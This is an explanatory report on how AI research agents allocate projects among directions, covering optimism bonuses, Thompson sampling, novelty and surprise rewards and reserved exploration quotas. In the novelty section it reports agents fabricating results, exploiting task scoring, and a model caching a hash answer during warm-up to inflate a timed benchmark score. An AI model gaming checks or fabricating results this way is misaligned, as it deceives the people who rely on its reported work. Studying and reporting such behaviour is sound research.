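Worse, the list of directions has no end. A direction with no projects has n = 0, which makes its bonus infinite, so UCB always picks an untried direction over one that has been tried. If the proposer comes up with new directions faster than the allocator can test them, no direction ever gets a second project.

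Practical systems avoid this by estimating an untried option's value from something else. Li and colleagues used the applicant's features. In PrimeScientist's budget-adaptive rule, an untried plan starts from its parent's average multiplied by the square root of the reflector's estimate of how promising the plan is, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the start of a search, a plan rated 0.04 gets a quarter of the weight of one rated 0.64, and the ratio grows as the budget runs down. This saves many trials, but it also lets the model's prior influence which plans are ever tested, which UCB did not allow.

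A milder compromise is to score each direction by the top of its plausible range under the prior. Under the Beta(1,4) prior from the original example, there is a 5% chance that B's success rate exceeds 53%. With 53% as its score, B ranks above A, which has 30%, and gets its first project at once. This works because Beta(1,4) is a vague belief. An allocator that was more confident B would fail would give it a lower score and might not try it for a long time. Thompson sampling, which picks each direction with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, has the same weakness.

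### Counts and confidence

The bonus depends on how the allocator divides projects into directions. If it splits B's ten projects into two directions of five, each gets a bonus of 1.36 instead of 0.96. If it combines A and B, the resulting direction has 100 projects and a bonus of 0.30, and B no longer has its own score. If it recorded each small variation on A as a new direction, the slightly longer warm-up phases that He and colleagues saw in their loop would each qualify for a large bonus, and the allocator could keep passing over B indefinitely.

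An alternative is to have the language model estimate its own uncertainty and explore accordingly, but current evidence is mostly discouraging. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models playing simple slot-machine games often settled early on a worse machine unless the prompt explicitly told them to explore.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, had five frontier models choose batches of experiments on seven datasets, covering problems such as protein engineering and catalyst design. The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces, but they avoided the options that a statistical model was most uncertain about and stayed close to experiments already listed in the prompt. On two of three measures, the frontier models' stated intent to explore did not correlate with how much they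 explored.

Akke and colleagues then gave the models a tool that supplied uncertainty estimates. This helped only partly, making the models' choices about as novel as those of a greedy statistical method. Removing the list of past experiments from the prompt restored exploration, which suggests that the models were anchoring on what they had just read. The models also overreacted to new results, so they could easily abandon a direction like B after one or two early failures.

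A model trained to predict experiments can do better. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on about 500,000 logged runs of machine-learning programs to predict a new program's output, including its score and any crash. They chose which candidate to run by adding an optimism bonus to its predicted score, based on the model's uncertainty about whether the program would run cleanly. In a test that changed only the bonus, the agent reached the 45th percentile of competition leaderboards on average with it and the 39th without it. In longer searches, the advantage over greedy selection was about two points, which is within the noise.

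Ko and colleagues call this measure an exploration proxy rather than a formal confidence bound, so the guarantees for UCB don't apply to it. The measure is useful because the model's score predictions tend to be less accurate when it gives a clean run a lower probability. But that pattern comes from tasks the model had trained on, where its predicted output matched the actual output 78% of the time. On three tasks left out of its training, the match rate was 53%, and a neglected research direction by definition has few past runs to train on.

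## Can Thompson sampling rescue a direction that the AI thinks is hopeless?

Thompson sampling can rescue a direction that the AI rates poorly if that rating is uncertain. If the rating is low with little uncertainty, the first trial may come too late to matter. William R. Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for clinical trials of two treatments. Most researchers ignored it until about 2010, when experiments showed that it performs well.

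### Drawing a plausible success rate

Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, describe three steps, which the allocator repeats for every project:

1. For each direction, draw one success rate at random from the current belief about that direction.
2. Fund the direction with the highest draw.
3. Update the belief about that direction with the result.

In the example of directions A and B, the allocator knows that A succeeds 30% of the time, so A's draw is always 0.30. B's draw comes from the Beta(1,4) prior and varies. If B's draw is 0.12, the project goes to A, and if it is 0.41, the project goes to B.

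There is a 24% chance that B's draw exceeds 0.30, which is also the probability the allocator assigns to B's true rate exceeding 0.30. Each direction therefore gets a share of projects equal to its current probability of being the best. Russo and colleagues illustrate this with three options. The first has succeeded 600 times in 1,000, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in five. The last two have the same observed success rate of 40%, but Thompson sampling picks the third 18% of the time and the second almost never, because after 1,000 trials the second is very unlikely to be the best. A rule that explored at random would waste half its exploration on the second option.

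In the example, it takes about four projects for B to get its first trial. A success raises B's chance of getting the next project to 53%, and a failure lowers it to 17%. If B succeeds once and then fails, greedy choice returns to A permanently, but Thompson sampling still gives B a 42% chance of getting the next project. On average, B gets more than 70 of the first 100 projects, and the allocator gets about 45 successes, much the same as with the standard optimism bonus.

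Thompson sampling also suits an allocator that starts many projects at once. If it launches 20 before any results come back, it makes 20 separate draws and sends about five projects to B. Greedy choice would send all 20 to A, and an optimism bonus would send all 20 to B unless it also counted unfinished projects. *Asynchronous Parallel Bayesian Optimisation via Thompson Sampling* (Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2017) proved that spreading a given number of trials over several parallel workers is essentially as good as running them one after another. When time is limited, letting each worker start a new trial as soon as it finishes the last one works better than making it wait for the others.

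### Low estimates and confident ones

Suppose instead that the allocator's prior for B is Beta(4,36), equivalent to 4 successes and 36 failures. A language model might have such a prior because the papers it trained on describe B as a dead end. The mean is now 10%, and the chance that B beats A is about 0.0008, so B gets about one project in 1,250.

| Belief about B | Mean | Chance that B beats A | Average wait for B's first project | Chance of no project in B among the first 100 |
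|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,4) | 20% | 24% | 4 projects | almost 0 |
| Beta(1,9) | 10% | 4% | 25 projects | 2% |
| Beta(4,36) | 10% | 0.08% | about 1,250 projects | 92% |
| Certain that B is below 30% | below 30% | 0 | never | 100% |

The second and third rows have the same mean, but B gets its first project about 50 times sooner under Beta(1,9). Most of the delay therefore comes from the allocator's confidence, not its low estimate.

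Under Beta(4,36), the first trial also changes little. A success raises B's share to about one project in 390, and a failure lowers it to one in 1,670. If B succeeded at its true rate of 50%, it would need about 40 projects to match A's estimate.

In the last row, B never gets a project. Evidence from elsewhere would not help either, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a prior of zero stays zero.

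### How regret depends on the prior

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, worked out how much a bad prior can cost. They studied two directions and two possible worlds, one of which is real. If the allocator initially gives the real world a small probability p, its worst-case regret over T projects is of the order of

√(T / p).

If the AI's prior gives the true state of the world a probability p close to 1, Thompson sampling's worst-case regret over T rounds is on the order of √((1 − p) × T). This is provably the best guarantee possible for Thompson sampling.

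In the hardest case Liu and Li found for a bad prior, as in the decoy problem with A and B, only results from the better direction can show which world is real. The allocator picks that direction with probability p, so it waits 1/p projects on average between trials of it. Liu and Li proved that results do not shorten this wait on average. The wait soon becomes short in most runs, but in a few, early failures make it so long that the average stays the same. They conclude that Thompson sampling can explore too little.

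Their formulas also give a rough idea of whether it pays to be less certain. Suppose that the allocator raises its probability that B is better from 1% to 10%. If B really is better, worst-case regret falls from about 10√T to 3.2√T. If B really is worse, regret rises from about 0.1√T to 0.32√T. The possible saving is around 30 times the possible cost. (These figures leave out constants, and the worst case for one prior is a different problem from the worst case for another.)

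Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, give a more general result for problems with any number of directions. They compare an allocator that has the correct prior with one that has a wrong prior. The expected loss from the wrong prior is at most

2 × H² × ε × R,

where H is the number of projects and R is the largest possible gap between the best and worst directions' success rates. The distance ε between the priors is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. H appears twice because a longer search has more chances for the two allocators to make different choices, and more projects left to suffer the consequences.

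Simchowitz and colleagues describe this as graceful degradation, but it is reassuring only for very small errors. With 100 projects and R equal to 1, an ε of 0.001 could lose up to 20 successes. At 0.005 the limit is all 100, so the formula no longer rules anything out. Beta(1,4) and Beta(4,36) are at least 0.24 apart, because the probability that B beats A differs by that much between them.

Over a very long search, the prior only needs to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the real world some positive probability. Thompson sampling would then eventually overcome B's Beta(4,36) prior. But Simchowitz and colleagues point out that many practical problems end long before this guarantee becomes useful.

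### What a wider prior costs

The obvious remedy is to widen the prior, for example by replacing Beta(4,36) with Beta(1,9). If B is the only doubtful direction and really does succeed only 10% of the time, Thompson sampling with the wider prior assigns it about four of the first 100 projects, and the agenda loses less than one success as a result.

Russo and colleagues measured how much a poorly matched prior increases regret in a simulated recommendation system that showed users 100 of 1,000 items at a time. Users liked a typical item only about 2% of the time. Over 20,000 rounds, Thompson sampling had a regret of 71.5 with a prior that matched this, and 82.5, or 15% more, with a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. An allocator of research projects has far fewer rounds to recover from a poorly matched prior.

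Thompson sampling also diverts more projects from A as the number of untried directions grows. With ten untried directions, each with a Beta(1,4) prior, the chance that at least one sampled rate exceeds 0.30 is 94%, so A at first gets only 6% of the projects. Russo and colleagues advise against Thompson sampling when there isn't time to try every option. In that case, it is better to try a few and stay with the best.

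Another remedy keeps the prior but takes several draws for each direction and uses the highest. With 100 draws, B's chance of getting a project under Beta(4,36) rises from 0.08% to about 8%. Simchowitz and colleagues show that this variant's worst-case sensitivity to a wrong prior grows in proportion to the number of draws. Extra draws don't help a direction whose chance of getting a project is already zero.

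Neither remedy would make Thompson sampling fund a pilot study that could show whether B works but could not itself be the most valuable project. Thompson sampling selects only options that might be the best, so it never selects one that is useful only for the information it provides.

### When the beliefs are only approximate

All this assumes that the allocator calculates its beliefs exactly. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, showed that even a small, persistent error can make regret grow in proportion to T, which is as bad as lock-in. Suppose an allocator should give B a 0.08% chance of being better but rounds this to zero. The error is only about 0.0008 by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two beliefs. But the allocator never tries B, and since A's results give no information about B, the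 error stays the same size and nothing corrects it.

Phan and colleagues repair this kind of error with a little forced exploration. On project t, the allocator picks a direction completely at random with a probability that shrinks over time, but slowly enough that the number of random picks has no limit. A probability of 1/t works. With two directions, that means about five random picks in the first 100 projects and ten in the first 10,000, half of them in B. Regret then grows more slowly than T, even if the error in the beliefs is large. The repair does not work for the opposite error, in which the allocator keeps giving a bad direction too high a chance.

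### Sampling from a language model's stated probabilities

A language model that chooses research projects has no explicit Beta distribution to draw from, but one substitute is to ask it for probabilities. Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026) did this with ARTS, a research agent described in *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery*. At each step, a model called the scientist reads the results so far, picks an earlier experiment to build on, and lists five possible next experiments, each with a probability. A separate program then draws one at random. When the model did the drawing itself, it tended to pick the first on its list. A second model writes and runs the code for the chosen experiment.

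Juneja and colleagues compared ARTS with three other search methods on 22 machine-learning tasks, with eight hours per run. ARTS had the best score on 16 tasks, and its average score was 15.3% higher than the next-best method's. It also searched more widely. In a hand-labeled sample of 111 experiments, 45% of those from ARTS tested a completely new hypothesis. The figure was 3% for AIRA, which uses scores to guide its search through a tree of experiments, and zero for the evolutionary method MLEvolve.

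Sampling probably explains only part of the results. When Juneja and colleagues removed the step of listing and sampling candidates, scores fell from 0.81 to 0.51 on a brain-activity task and from 0.89 to 0.61 on a task of reading old Japanese script, on a scale where 1 matches the best human result. Removing an initial study of the data and code lowered scores slightly more on both tasks. The instructions also told the scientist to switch to an unexplored kind of change whenever one kind made up over half its attempts, which would widen the search even without random draws.

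Another problem with the comparison is that ARTS used OpenAI's o3 as its scientist, while rivals with a single model for reasoning and coding used Gemini 3 Flash. When Juneja and colleagues made Gemini 3 Flash the scientist in ARTS, it barely improved on the starting code in a language-modeling task and did worse than two of the three rivals.

It is also doubtful that ARTS does Thompson sampling, which requires the probability that each direction is the best, given the results so far. The scientist is asked for honest probabilities that add up to 1, but the instructions don't specify what they are probabilities of. Juneja and colleagues interpret them as the model's "current belief about which hypotheses are worth trying". This is a different quantity, because an experiment can be worth trying even if it is unlikely to be the best. Later in the search, the scientist is also asked to favor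 less likely ideas, which deliberately departs from Thompson sampling.

One could test the probabilities by running all five candidates many times and checking whether those rated at 30% are the best about 30% of the time. ARTS ran only the candidate it drew, so its logs don't contain the data for this test. Nothing forces the scientist to update its probabilities by Bayes' rule after a result, either. Akke and colleagues found that models overreact to new results, so the updates could be too large.

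Crude probabilities may sometimes help a neglected direction. In one reported case the scientist gave its candidates 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. A model that uses such round numbers might give B 5%, which would give it one project in 20 instead of one in 1,250. But this works only if the model lists B, because the probabilities of the listed candidates add up to 1, which leaves zero for every other direction.

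## Does rewarding novelty lead to better research or only to stranger research?

Rewarding novelty can lead to better results when the obvious approach fails and each attempt takes few resources. In research run by AI agents, it has so far made ideas more unusual, but there is little evidence that it has improved the best results.

Optimism bonuses and Thompson sampling favor a direction because it might be good. A novelty reward ignores how good the direction might be, so an allocator would earn credit even for trying a new direction it was certain would fail. But the credit has to affect what the system selects or learns. Tang and Yang's agents were prompted for novelty and still produced narrow ideas.

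### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, took this idea to its extreme. Their method, novelty search, evolves a population of candidate solutions by repeatedly copying and altering the most novel ones. It ignores the objective, except to check whether any candidate has reached it. A candidate x gets the score

novelty(x) = [d(x, y₁) + d(x, y₂) + … + d(x, yₖ)] / k,

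where y₁ to yₖ are the k candidates most similar to x, and d is the distance between two candidates. The comparison covers the current population and an archive of past candidates that were unusual when they first appeared. The archive discourages the search from going back to places it has already left. Distance depends on what candidates do, so two candidates with different designs but the same behavior are at distance zero.

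Lehman and Stanley tested the method on a simulated robot navigating mazes. A small neural network steers the robot, using sensors that measure the distance to nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal. The conventional approach scores each network by how close the robot is to the goal when time runs out, and breeds the next generation from the best scorers. But the mazes contain dead ends close to the goal. A robot that ends up there scores well, and most small changes to its network lower the score, so the population gathers in these dead ends. To reach the goal in the harder maze, the robot must first pass through areas with much lower scores.

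Novelty search instead scored each network by how far its robot ended up from the nearest final positions of other robots. The first robot to enter a dead end gets a high score, but once several have stopped there, another one gets almost nothing. To keep scoring well, robots have to end up somewhere new, and eventually one of the new places is the goal. Novelty search reached the goal in significantly fewer trials than the conventional approach. On hard mazes it succeeded nearly every time, while the conventional approach almost always failed.

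Distance to the goal is an accurate measurement in these mazes but a bad guide to which robots are worth building on. Lehman and Stanley call such problems deceptive because the objective does not reward the stepping stones that lead to it. Their everyday example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get out, you first have to push them together, which looks like the wrong direction.

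In the problem with directions A and B, projects in B succeed more often than projects in A from the start, and the allocator only lacks the data to see it. In a deceptive problem, by contrast, early results from the better direction are worse, so collecting them makes the allocator more confident in the wrong choice. An optimism bonus would shrink as those failures came in, but a novelty reward does not depend on them, so it can keep a line of work going through a bad start.

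Lehman and Stanley think novelty search suits problems with a misleading objective, an intuitive way to describe behavior, and limits on possible behavior. Research often meets the first condition. The loop that He and colleagues describe, for example, dropped structural changes that would have succeeded after two or three attempts. The other two conditions are harder to meet. A maze limits where a robot can go, but research projects can differ from earlier ones in endless ways, most of them useless. Testing a simulated robot also takes far fewer resources than running an experiment.

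Under the formula, a novelty reward would favor direction B at first. Suppose an archive holds 100 projects in A and none in B. As before, let two projects be 0.5 apart if they share a direction and 0.7 apart if they don't, and let k be 10. A new project in A then scores 0.50, and one in B scores 0.70. Each project added in B lowers the next one's score by 0.02, so after ten of them, new projects in either direction score the same, whether or not B's projects succeeded.

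If five of the ten succeeded, an allocator that started with the Beta(1,4) prior would estimate B's success rate at 40%, and even greedy choice would stay with B. With the more confident Beta(4,36) prior, the estimate would be only 18%, and greedy choice would go back to A. The trials that the novelty reward guarantees B may therefore be too few for the allocator to keep choosing it. The reward would also give about ten projects to every other untried direction, however poor, or about 2,000 projects for the 200 directions in the earlier example.

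### Surprise and the noisy TV

A surprise reward gives credit for results that differ from the system's predictions. *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (2018) describes a version that predicts the search's direction from recent trends. If each batch of projects has used larger models than the last, this method would reward a return to small models, whereas novelty search would reward even larger ones because they are new.

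For research agents, a more direct measure is how far a result changes the agent's beliefs. AutoDiscovery, a system that searches datasets for findings, uses this measure. It proposes hypotheses and writes programs to test them. Before each test, it asks a language model several times to rate the hypothesis from "definitely false" (0) to "definitely true" (1), and it asks again once the result is in. It then favors lines of inquiry in which the ratings changed a lot.

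Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* that many of these surprises were spurious, because the model's first answer never took into account what the search had already found. For example, after finding that a fish species grows faster in warm lakes, such a system could count its faster growth in warm rivers as another surprise.

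Agarwal and colleagues counted a shift of at least 0.3 as a surprise, which gave about 85 surprises in an average run of 200 hypotheses. When they let the model read the 25 most similar earlier findings before answering, the number fell by 37%. About 54% of the original surprises disappeared, but the reading also created new ones, equal to 16% of the original number. Human experts similarly judged that earlier findings already pointed to 30% of the surprises they checked in neuroscience and 25% in social science.

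With the corrected reward, AutoDiscovery found almost exactly as many genuine surprises as before, because it still picked its next hypothesis at random from those available at the chosen point in the search. Agarwal and colleagues replaced the random pick with two rules. One discards hypotheses that earlier findings already provide evidence about, and the other prefers those least similar to anything tested, much like Lehman and Stanley's novelty score. Together, the rules raised the number of genuine surprises by 31%. This is evidence that the search became less repetitive, but surprising findings aren't necessarily important.

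Rewarding surprise can also attract a system to noise. A robot that earns a reward whenever it fails to predict what it will see next will keep watching a television showing static, because static never becomes predictable. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. In research, the equivalent could be a benchmark whose scores change with the random seed, or an experiment with too few samples.

Directions A and B show how this could cause lock-in. Suppose the reward is the gap between a project's forecast and its outcome, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0. The allocator forecasts 0.3 for a project in A, so the gap is 0.7 after a success and 0.3 after a failure, or 0.42 on average. That average will still be 0.42 after a thousand projects. For a project in B, the allocator forecasts 0.2 and expects an average gap of 0.32. If it always picks the project with the largest expected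 gap, it will pick A every time.

The result is different if the reward is the change in the allocator's estimate of a direction's success rate. The allocator already knows A's rate, so A earns nothing. Under the Beta(1,4) prior, a success in B raises the estimate by 13 percentage points and a failure lowers it by 3, so B gets the project. The reward then fades, as it should, as the allocator learns B's rate.

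Ren (2026), in *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable*, suggests a related test for new concepts made by generative models. One model creates a candidate, and a second takes a few learning steps on it. The candidate counts as creative if the second model finds it unfamiliar at first but learns it quickly. Static would fail because it stays just as unpredictable after a few exposures. But a research direction could fail unfairly if its early results make sense only after years of work.

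### Novel ideas in machine-learning research

*IDEAgent* (2026) argues that systems that optimize ideas only for quality or only for diversity tend to produce either near-duplicates or many trivial and unsound ideas. Quality-diversity methods optimize for both. The best known, MAP-Elites, divides the possible solutions into regions and keeps the best one from each, as *Concept-Guided Prompting Strategies Increase Diversity in LLM-Generated Recipe Populations* (2026) explains. The best research project in one region would therefore stay in the collection even if every project in another region were better.

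The largest test of such methods on research agents is *Heuresis* (2026), by Antoniades, Nathani and colleagues. They compared six search strategies over 3,222 scored runs in language model pretraining, reinforcement learning, and unlearning (removing something a model has learned).

| Strategy | Type | General idea |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Baseline | Build on the best result so far |
| MAP-Elites | Archive | Keep the best result in each region |
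| Go-Explore | Archive | Return to a stored result and explore from there |
| Islands | Evolutionary | Evolve several separate populations |
| Curiosity | Divergent | Favor what is unfamiliar |
| Omni | Divergent | Favor what a language model finds interestingly new |

None of the ideas was rated "Original", and only a few were rated "Minor Similarity" to earlier work. Only one of those few reached the top ten by quality across all the strategies and areas. None of the more novel ideas scored close to the best of the known recipes.

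Antoniades and colleagues conclude that the strategies can steer ideas toward quality, diversity or novelty but do not expand the "quality-novelty frontier", the set of best available trade-offs between quality and novelty. Suppose a familiar project scores 80 for quality and 1 for novelty, a bolder one 70 and 3, and a radical one 50 and 5. A strategy that rewards novelty produces more projects like the radical one and fewer like the familiar one. Expanding the frontier would mean finding a project that scores 80 for quality and 3 for novelty.

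The result is evidence against novelty rewards soon raising scores enough to justify their use. It is weaker evidence about lock-in, for two reasons. First, many people have spent years tuning known recipes, so a new idea could score lower initially and still be the better one to develop. Second, *Heuresis* rated originality against earlier published work, whereas escaping lock-in requires an allocator to try directions it has neglected. Direction B might have a large literature, so a project there could be unoriginal and still help the allocator escape.

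Antoniades and colleagues also confirmed 40 fabrications by agents among 1,628 scored runs, or about 2.5%. Even this small share could fill a top ten if the fake results scored high, and the search would then build on them.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, found more shortcuts than novel solutions even without a novelty reward. They gave seven frontier models 36 tasks, such as speeding up a program or improving a model, allowing 2 to 12 hours per attempt. They kept the best of three attempts for each model and task, for a total of 252 solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted these into eight categories, and the researchers reviewed every solution it labeled novel.

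Only three solutions (1.2%) kept the "novel" label, while 16 (6.3%) exploited the way the task was scored. The largest category, with 111 solutions, added several established techniques to a standard approach. All three novel solutions used familiar components in an unusual way. One predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how things were moving and shifting the previous frame to match. None of the three came from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which scored highest when only the best of each model's three attempts counted.

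The comparison of 3 with 16 is a little uneven because the manual review could only remove solutions from the novel category. Picking the best-scoring attempt may also have hidden novel ones that scored lower. But the shortcuts point to a real danger, because rewarding unusual methods would favor more of them when agents can exploit the score. In a separate test of whether agents could carry lessons from one task to another, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to speed up a standard hashing calculation. It stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test, which raised its score without making the calculation faster.

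A gentler push toward change worked better in one of Li and colleagues' other experiments. They used an AI to improve the software around an agent, and the AI added a reminder, shown after every five saved changes, to check whether progress had stalled and, if so, to try a larger structural change. On one task the agent then stopped refining its Python code and switched to C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. Using C to make a program faster is a well-known technique, but the agent had not tried it earlier in that run.

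Whether a wider search helps also depends on how common improvements are. Zou, Lam and colleagues compared agent strategies on 18 machine-learning tasks in *FML-bench* (2026). Greedy search tended to do better where there were many ways to improve, and broader search where there were few. Final performance was significantly associated with focused exploration but not with the diversity of an agent's solutions, so variety alone seems to help little when the search is unfocused.

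### Training a model to be original

Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*. "Night science" is the loose, exploratory side of research, as opposed to the "day science" of testing hypotheses. The researchers trained two small open models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to write long-term research proposals given only the title of a US National Science Foundation grant.

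For each proposal, the model takes up to five steps. It can search for papers, simulate a debate or challenge an assumption, and it chooses how unconventional to be on a five-level scale. A search at the lowest level looks for background on the topic, while one at the highest level looks in distant fields. The reward gives equal weight to the proposal's distance from earlier work, its feasibility and its relevance. Feasibility depends on the weakest part of the plan, so a strange proposal that could not work gains little.

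The outcome measure was how often a proposal beat a reference proposal for the same grant. Real grant applications are not public, so GPT-5.1 reconstructed the references from grant abstracts, outcome reports and later papers. GPT-5.1 also judged which proposal was more original, after seeing the published paper closest to each. A different model, trained to predict which of two papers would get more citations, judged impact.

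| 8-billion-parameter model | More original than reference | Higher predicted impact than reference |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, single request | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Untrained, with creativity levels | 4.3% | 1.9% |
| Trained, without creativity levels | 46.6% | 24.9% |
| Trained, with creativity levels | 56.3% | 29.9% |
| Same, plus reward for intermediate steps | 61.6% | 26.2% |

Telling the model to be creative made little difference until it had been trained, and most of the gain came from the training itself. Predicted impact rose along with originality, so the proposals were not merely stranger. The 14-billion-parameter version did better still, at 69% for originality and 33% for impact.

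In the last row, Kargupta and colleagues also rewarded each step for opening a new direction and contributing to the proposal. Individual proposals became more original, but their predicted impact fell. The extra reward also narrowed the range of research across the whole collection, with the effective number of categories dropping from 6.6 to 6.0 out of seven.

One proposal from this version, on improving online lectures, would have an AI insert deliberate errors for students to find. The idea is distinctive, but the proposal contained numerical claims that nobody could verify.

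All these results are opinions about proposals, since nobody carried out the research. Two human annotators checked a subset and agreed with the model judges 72% of the time on originality and 77% on impact. Even the best model lost two-thirds of its comparisons on impact. This result may underrate the unusual proposals, because a model that predicts citations is trained on past citations, and researchers rarely cite work in directions they neglect.

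### Deciding what counts as new

How well a novelty reward works depends on how it measures difference. He and colleagues observed a search that narrowed while the text of its code changes stayed varied, so a reward based on that text would have stayed high as the search narrowed. Tang and Yang's agents mostly proposed new methods for old questions, so they would score well on novelty of method and badly on novelty of question.

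The choice of novelty measure can reverse a comparison between methods. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) tested five ways of supplying papers to models before they proposed ideas. The ranking of the five changed depending on whether novelty was local or relative to the wider literature. The effect of reading the papers also varied by topic. In reinforcement learning, all five methods made ideas more diverse but lowered their quality, while in scientific and cognitive applications they made ideas less diverse but raised their quality.

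Many systems ask a language model whether an idea is new instead of choosing a distance formula. *ResearchGym* (2026) warns that agents can get high ratings from such judges with superficial novelty, and that the ratings correlate poorly with the results of running the experiment. This matters for results like those of *EvoGens* (2026), an evolutionary idea generator that beat its rivals on novelty and diversity but not on quality. If its novelty is superficial, it has no advantage in quality to make up for that.

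Models also mistake old ideas for new ones. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, tested this with 200 examples from biology papers that appeared after their model's training data ended. Since the ideas were already in print, a good judge should have rated them as not novel. Without web search, Co-Scientist's reviewing agent gave them an average novelty rating of 6.14 ("very likely novel"). With web search, the average fell to 2.38 ("trivially modified").

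The search also raised the agent's average rating of the ideas' correctness from 7.4 to 8.46, again a move in the right direction. Without the search, a novelty incentive would have rewarded rediscoveries.

The test was fairly easy, because the search could find the papers the ideas came from. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Co-Scientist can miss work behind paywalls and has little access to negative results. If many labs had tried a direction, failed and published nothing, the system would classify it as new, and a novelty reward would steer the next project toward it.

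## How does a reserved exploration budget work inside an AI research loop?

A reserved exploration budget, or quota, sets aside trials for a neglected research direction, no matter how poorly the allocator rates it. Those trials change the agenda only if there are enough of them to change the allocator's rating.

### Four kinds of quota

| Kind | How it could work for directions A and B |
|---|---|
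| Fixed share of spending | At least 10% of the compute goes to B |
| Every k-th project | Projects 10, 20, 30 and so on go to B |
| Minimum exploration period | The first 20 projects alternate between A and B, and then the allocator chooses freely |
| Scheduled branching | After projects 33 and 66, the loop splits into parallel branches, runs each for a while and continues from the best |

Reserving a share of compute is different from reserving a share of projects when some projects need more compute than others. If a project in area B needs three times as much compute as one in area A, giving B every tenth project uses 25% of the compute. Reserving 10% of the compute for B would support far fewer B projects.

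*LLMZero* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that looks for good settings for training language models, mostly by resuming an earlier training run with changed settings. The software reserves a minimum share of runs for fresh starts. If there is less than one fresh start for every five resumed runs, it forces the next run to start from scratch and hides the earlier checkpoints from the model that proposes the settings.

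Rotating through types of experiment works much like reserving every k-th project for exploration. In *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), agents improve models that recommend content and advertisements to users. A fixed rotation sets the type of the next experiment, such as trying a method from a paper, refining an earlier result or combining two results. The agent then picks a specific experiment of that type.

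An exploration period can be as simple as a line in a prompt. *AlphaLab* (2026) prompts the model to explore freely while more than 20 experiments remain, and to run only experiments with strong evidence behind them once fewer than five are left. Nothing enforces this instruction, so it is closer to advice than to a quota.

*Camyla* (2026), a system for medical imaging research, has a stricter rule, but when its exploration will end is less predictable. It spreads its trials over several proposals until one beats the baseline, then always builds on the best result so far, so one lucky result can end the exploration. If an allocator alternated between A and B, starting with A, and committed to whichever succeeded first, it would commit to A 46% of the time.

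### How a quota differs from a bonus

An optimism bonus raises B's score, but B still gets a project only when its score is higher than A's. Under Thompson sampling, B's chance of getting a project depends on the prior, and it is tiny under the confident Beta(4,36) prior. A 10% quota gives B ten of the first 100 projects under any prior, even one that gives B no chance of success.

A quota is wasteful for the same reason. Suppose B succeeds only 20% of the time. A permanent 10% quota would put 1,000 of the first 10,000 projects there and lose about 100 successes, compared with the Lai–Robbins minimum of about 36 for a reliable method. The quota keeps losing one success per 100 projects, so its regret grows in proportion to T, as it does under lock-in, but 20 times more slowly.

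The cost does not end when the quota has done its job. Once the allocator prefers B, the reserved projects have to go to something it likes less. If that is A, the quota loses two successes per 100 projects. (How large the share should be, and when it should shrink, is a separate problem.)

*Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* (2026) argues for exploring less on a small budget, because standard tree search spends too much on unpromising alternatives before it has developed the promising ones. Its method opens a new branch only when the score at that point justifies the cost, and it gained 5.5% on average over search methods designed for each task. This approach is nearly the opposite of a quota. It saves money when the scores are right, but it does not protect a direction whose score is unfairly low.

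### How many trials overturn a prior

Suppose a 10% quota gives B ten of the first 100 projects, and the allocator keeps the other 90 in A until a review at the end. About five of the ten succeed, which raises the Beta(1,4) estimate to 40%, as the ten trials from a novelty reward did, so the allocator switches to B. The first 100 projects produce about 32 successes, compared with 30 under greedy choice, and the next 100 should produce close to 50.

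B has an 83% chance of getting the four or more successes in ten trials that it needs to overtake A by the review. If the allocator can switch after any result instead of waiting for the review, B has a 92% chance of taking the lead at some point during those ten trials. B may fall behind again after a few failures, but the quota keeps giving it new trials, so it can still recover, which it could not do under greedy choice.

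With the Beta(4,36) prior, five successes leave the estimate at 18%. Ten successes in ten would raise it only to 28%, still below A's 30%, so no results from this quota could make the allocator switch within the first 100 projects.

The number of trials needed follows from the update rule. If the prior is Beta(a,b) and B succeeds at rate q, the estimate after n trials is about (a + qn) / (a + b + n). This exceeds A's known rate p when

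n > [p(a + b) − a] / (q − p).

For Beta(4,36), that is (12 − 4) / 0.2, so B needs more than 40 trials.

| Prior for B | Estimate after ten trials | Trials needed to overtake A | Total projects at a 10% quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,4) | 40% | 3 | 30 |
| Beta(1,9) | 30% | 11 | 110 |
| Beta(4,36) | 18% | 41 | 410 |

The table assumes that B succeeds at exactly its true rate of 50%. If B's true rate were 35%, the last row would need more than 160 trials, because q − p would be a quarter as large.

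Ten trials are too little evidence to justify ignoring the prior and comparing only the raw results. A direction no better than A would still get five or more successes in ten about 15% of the time, so an allocator that always switched on such a result would often switch to a direction that was no better.

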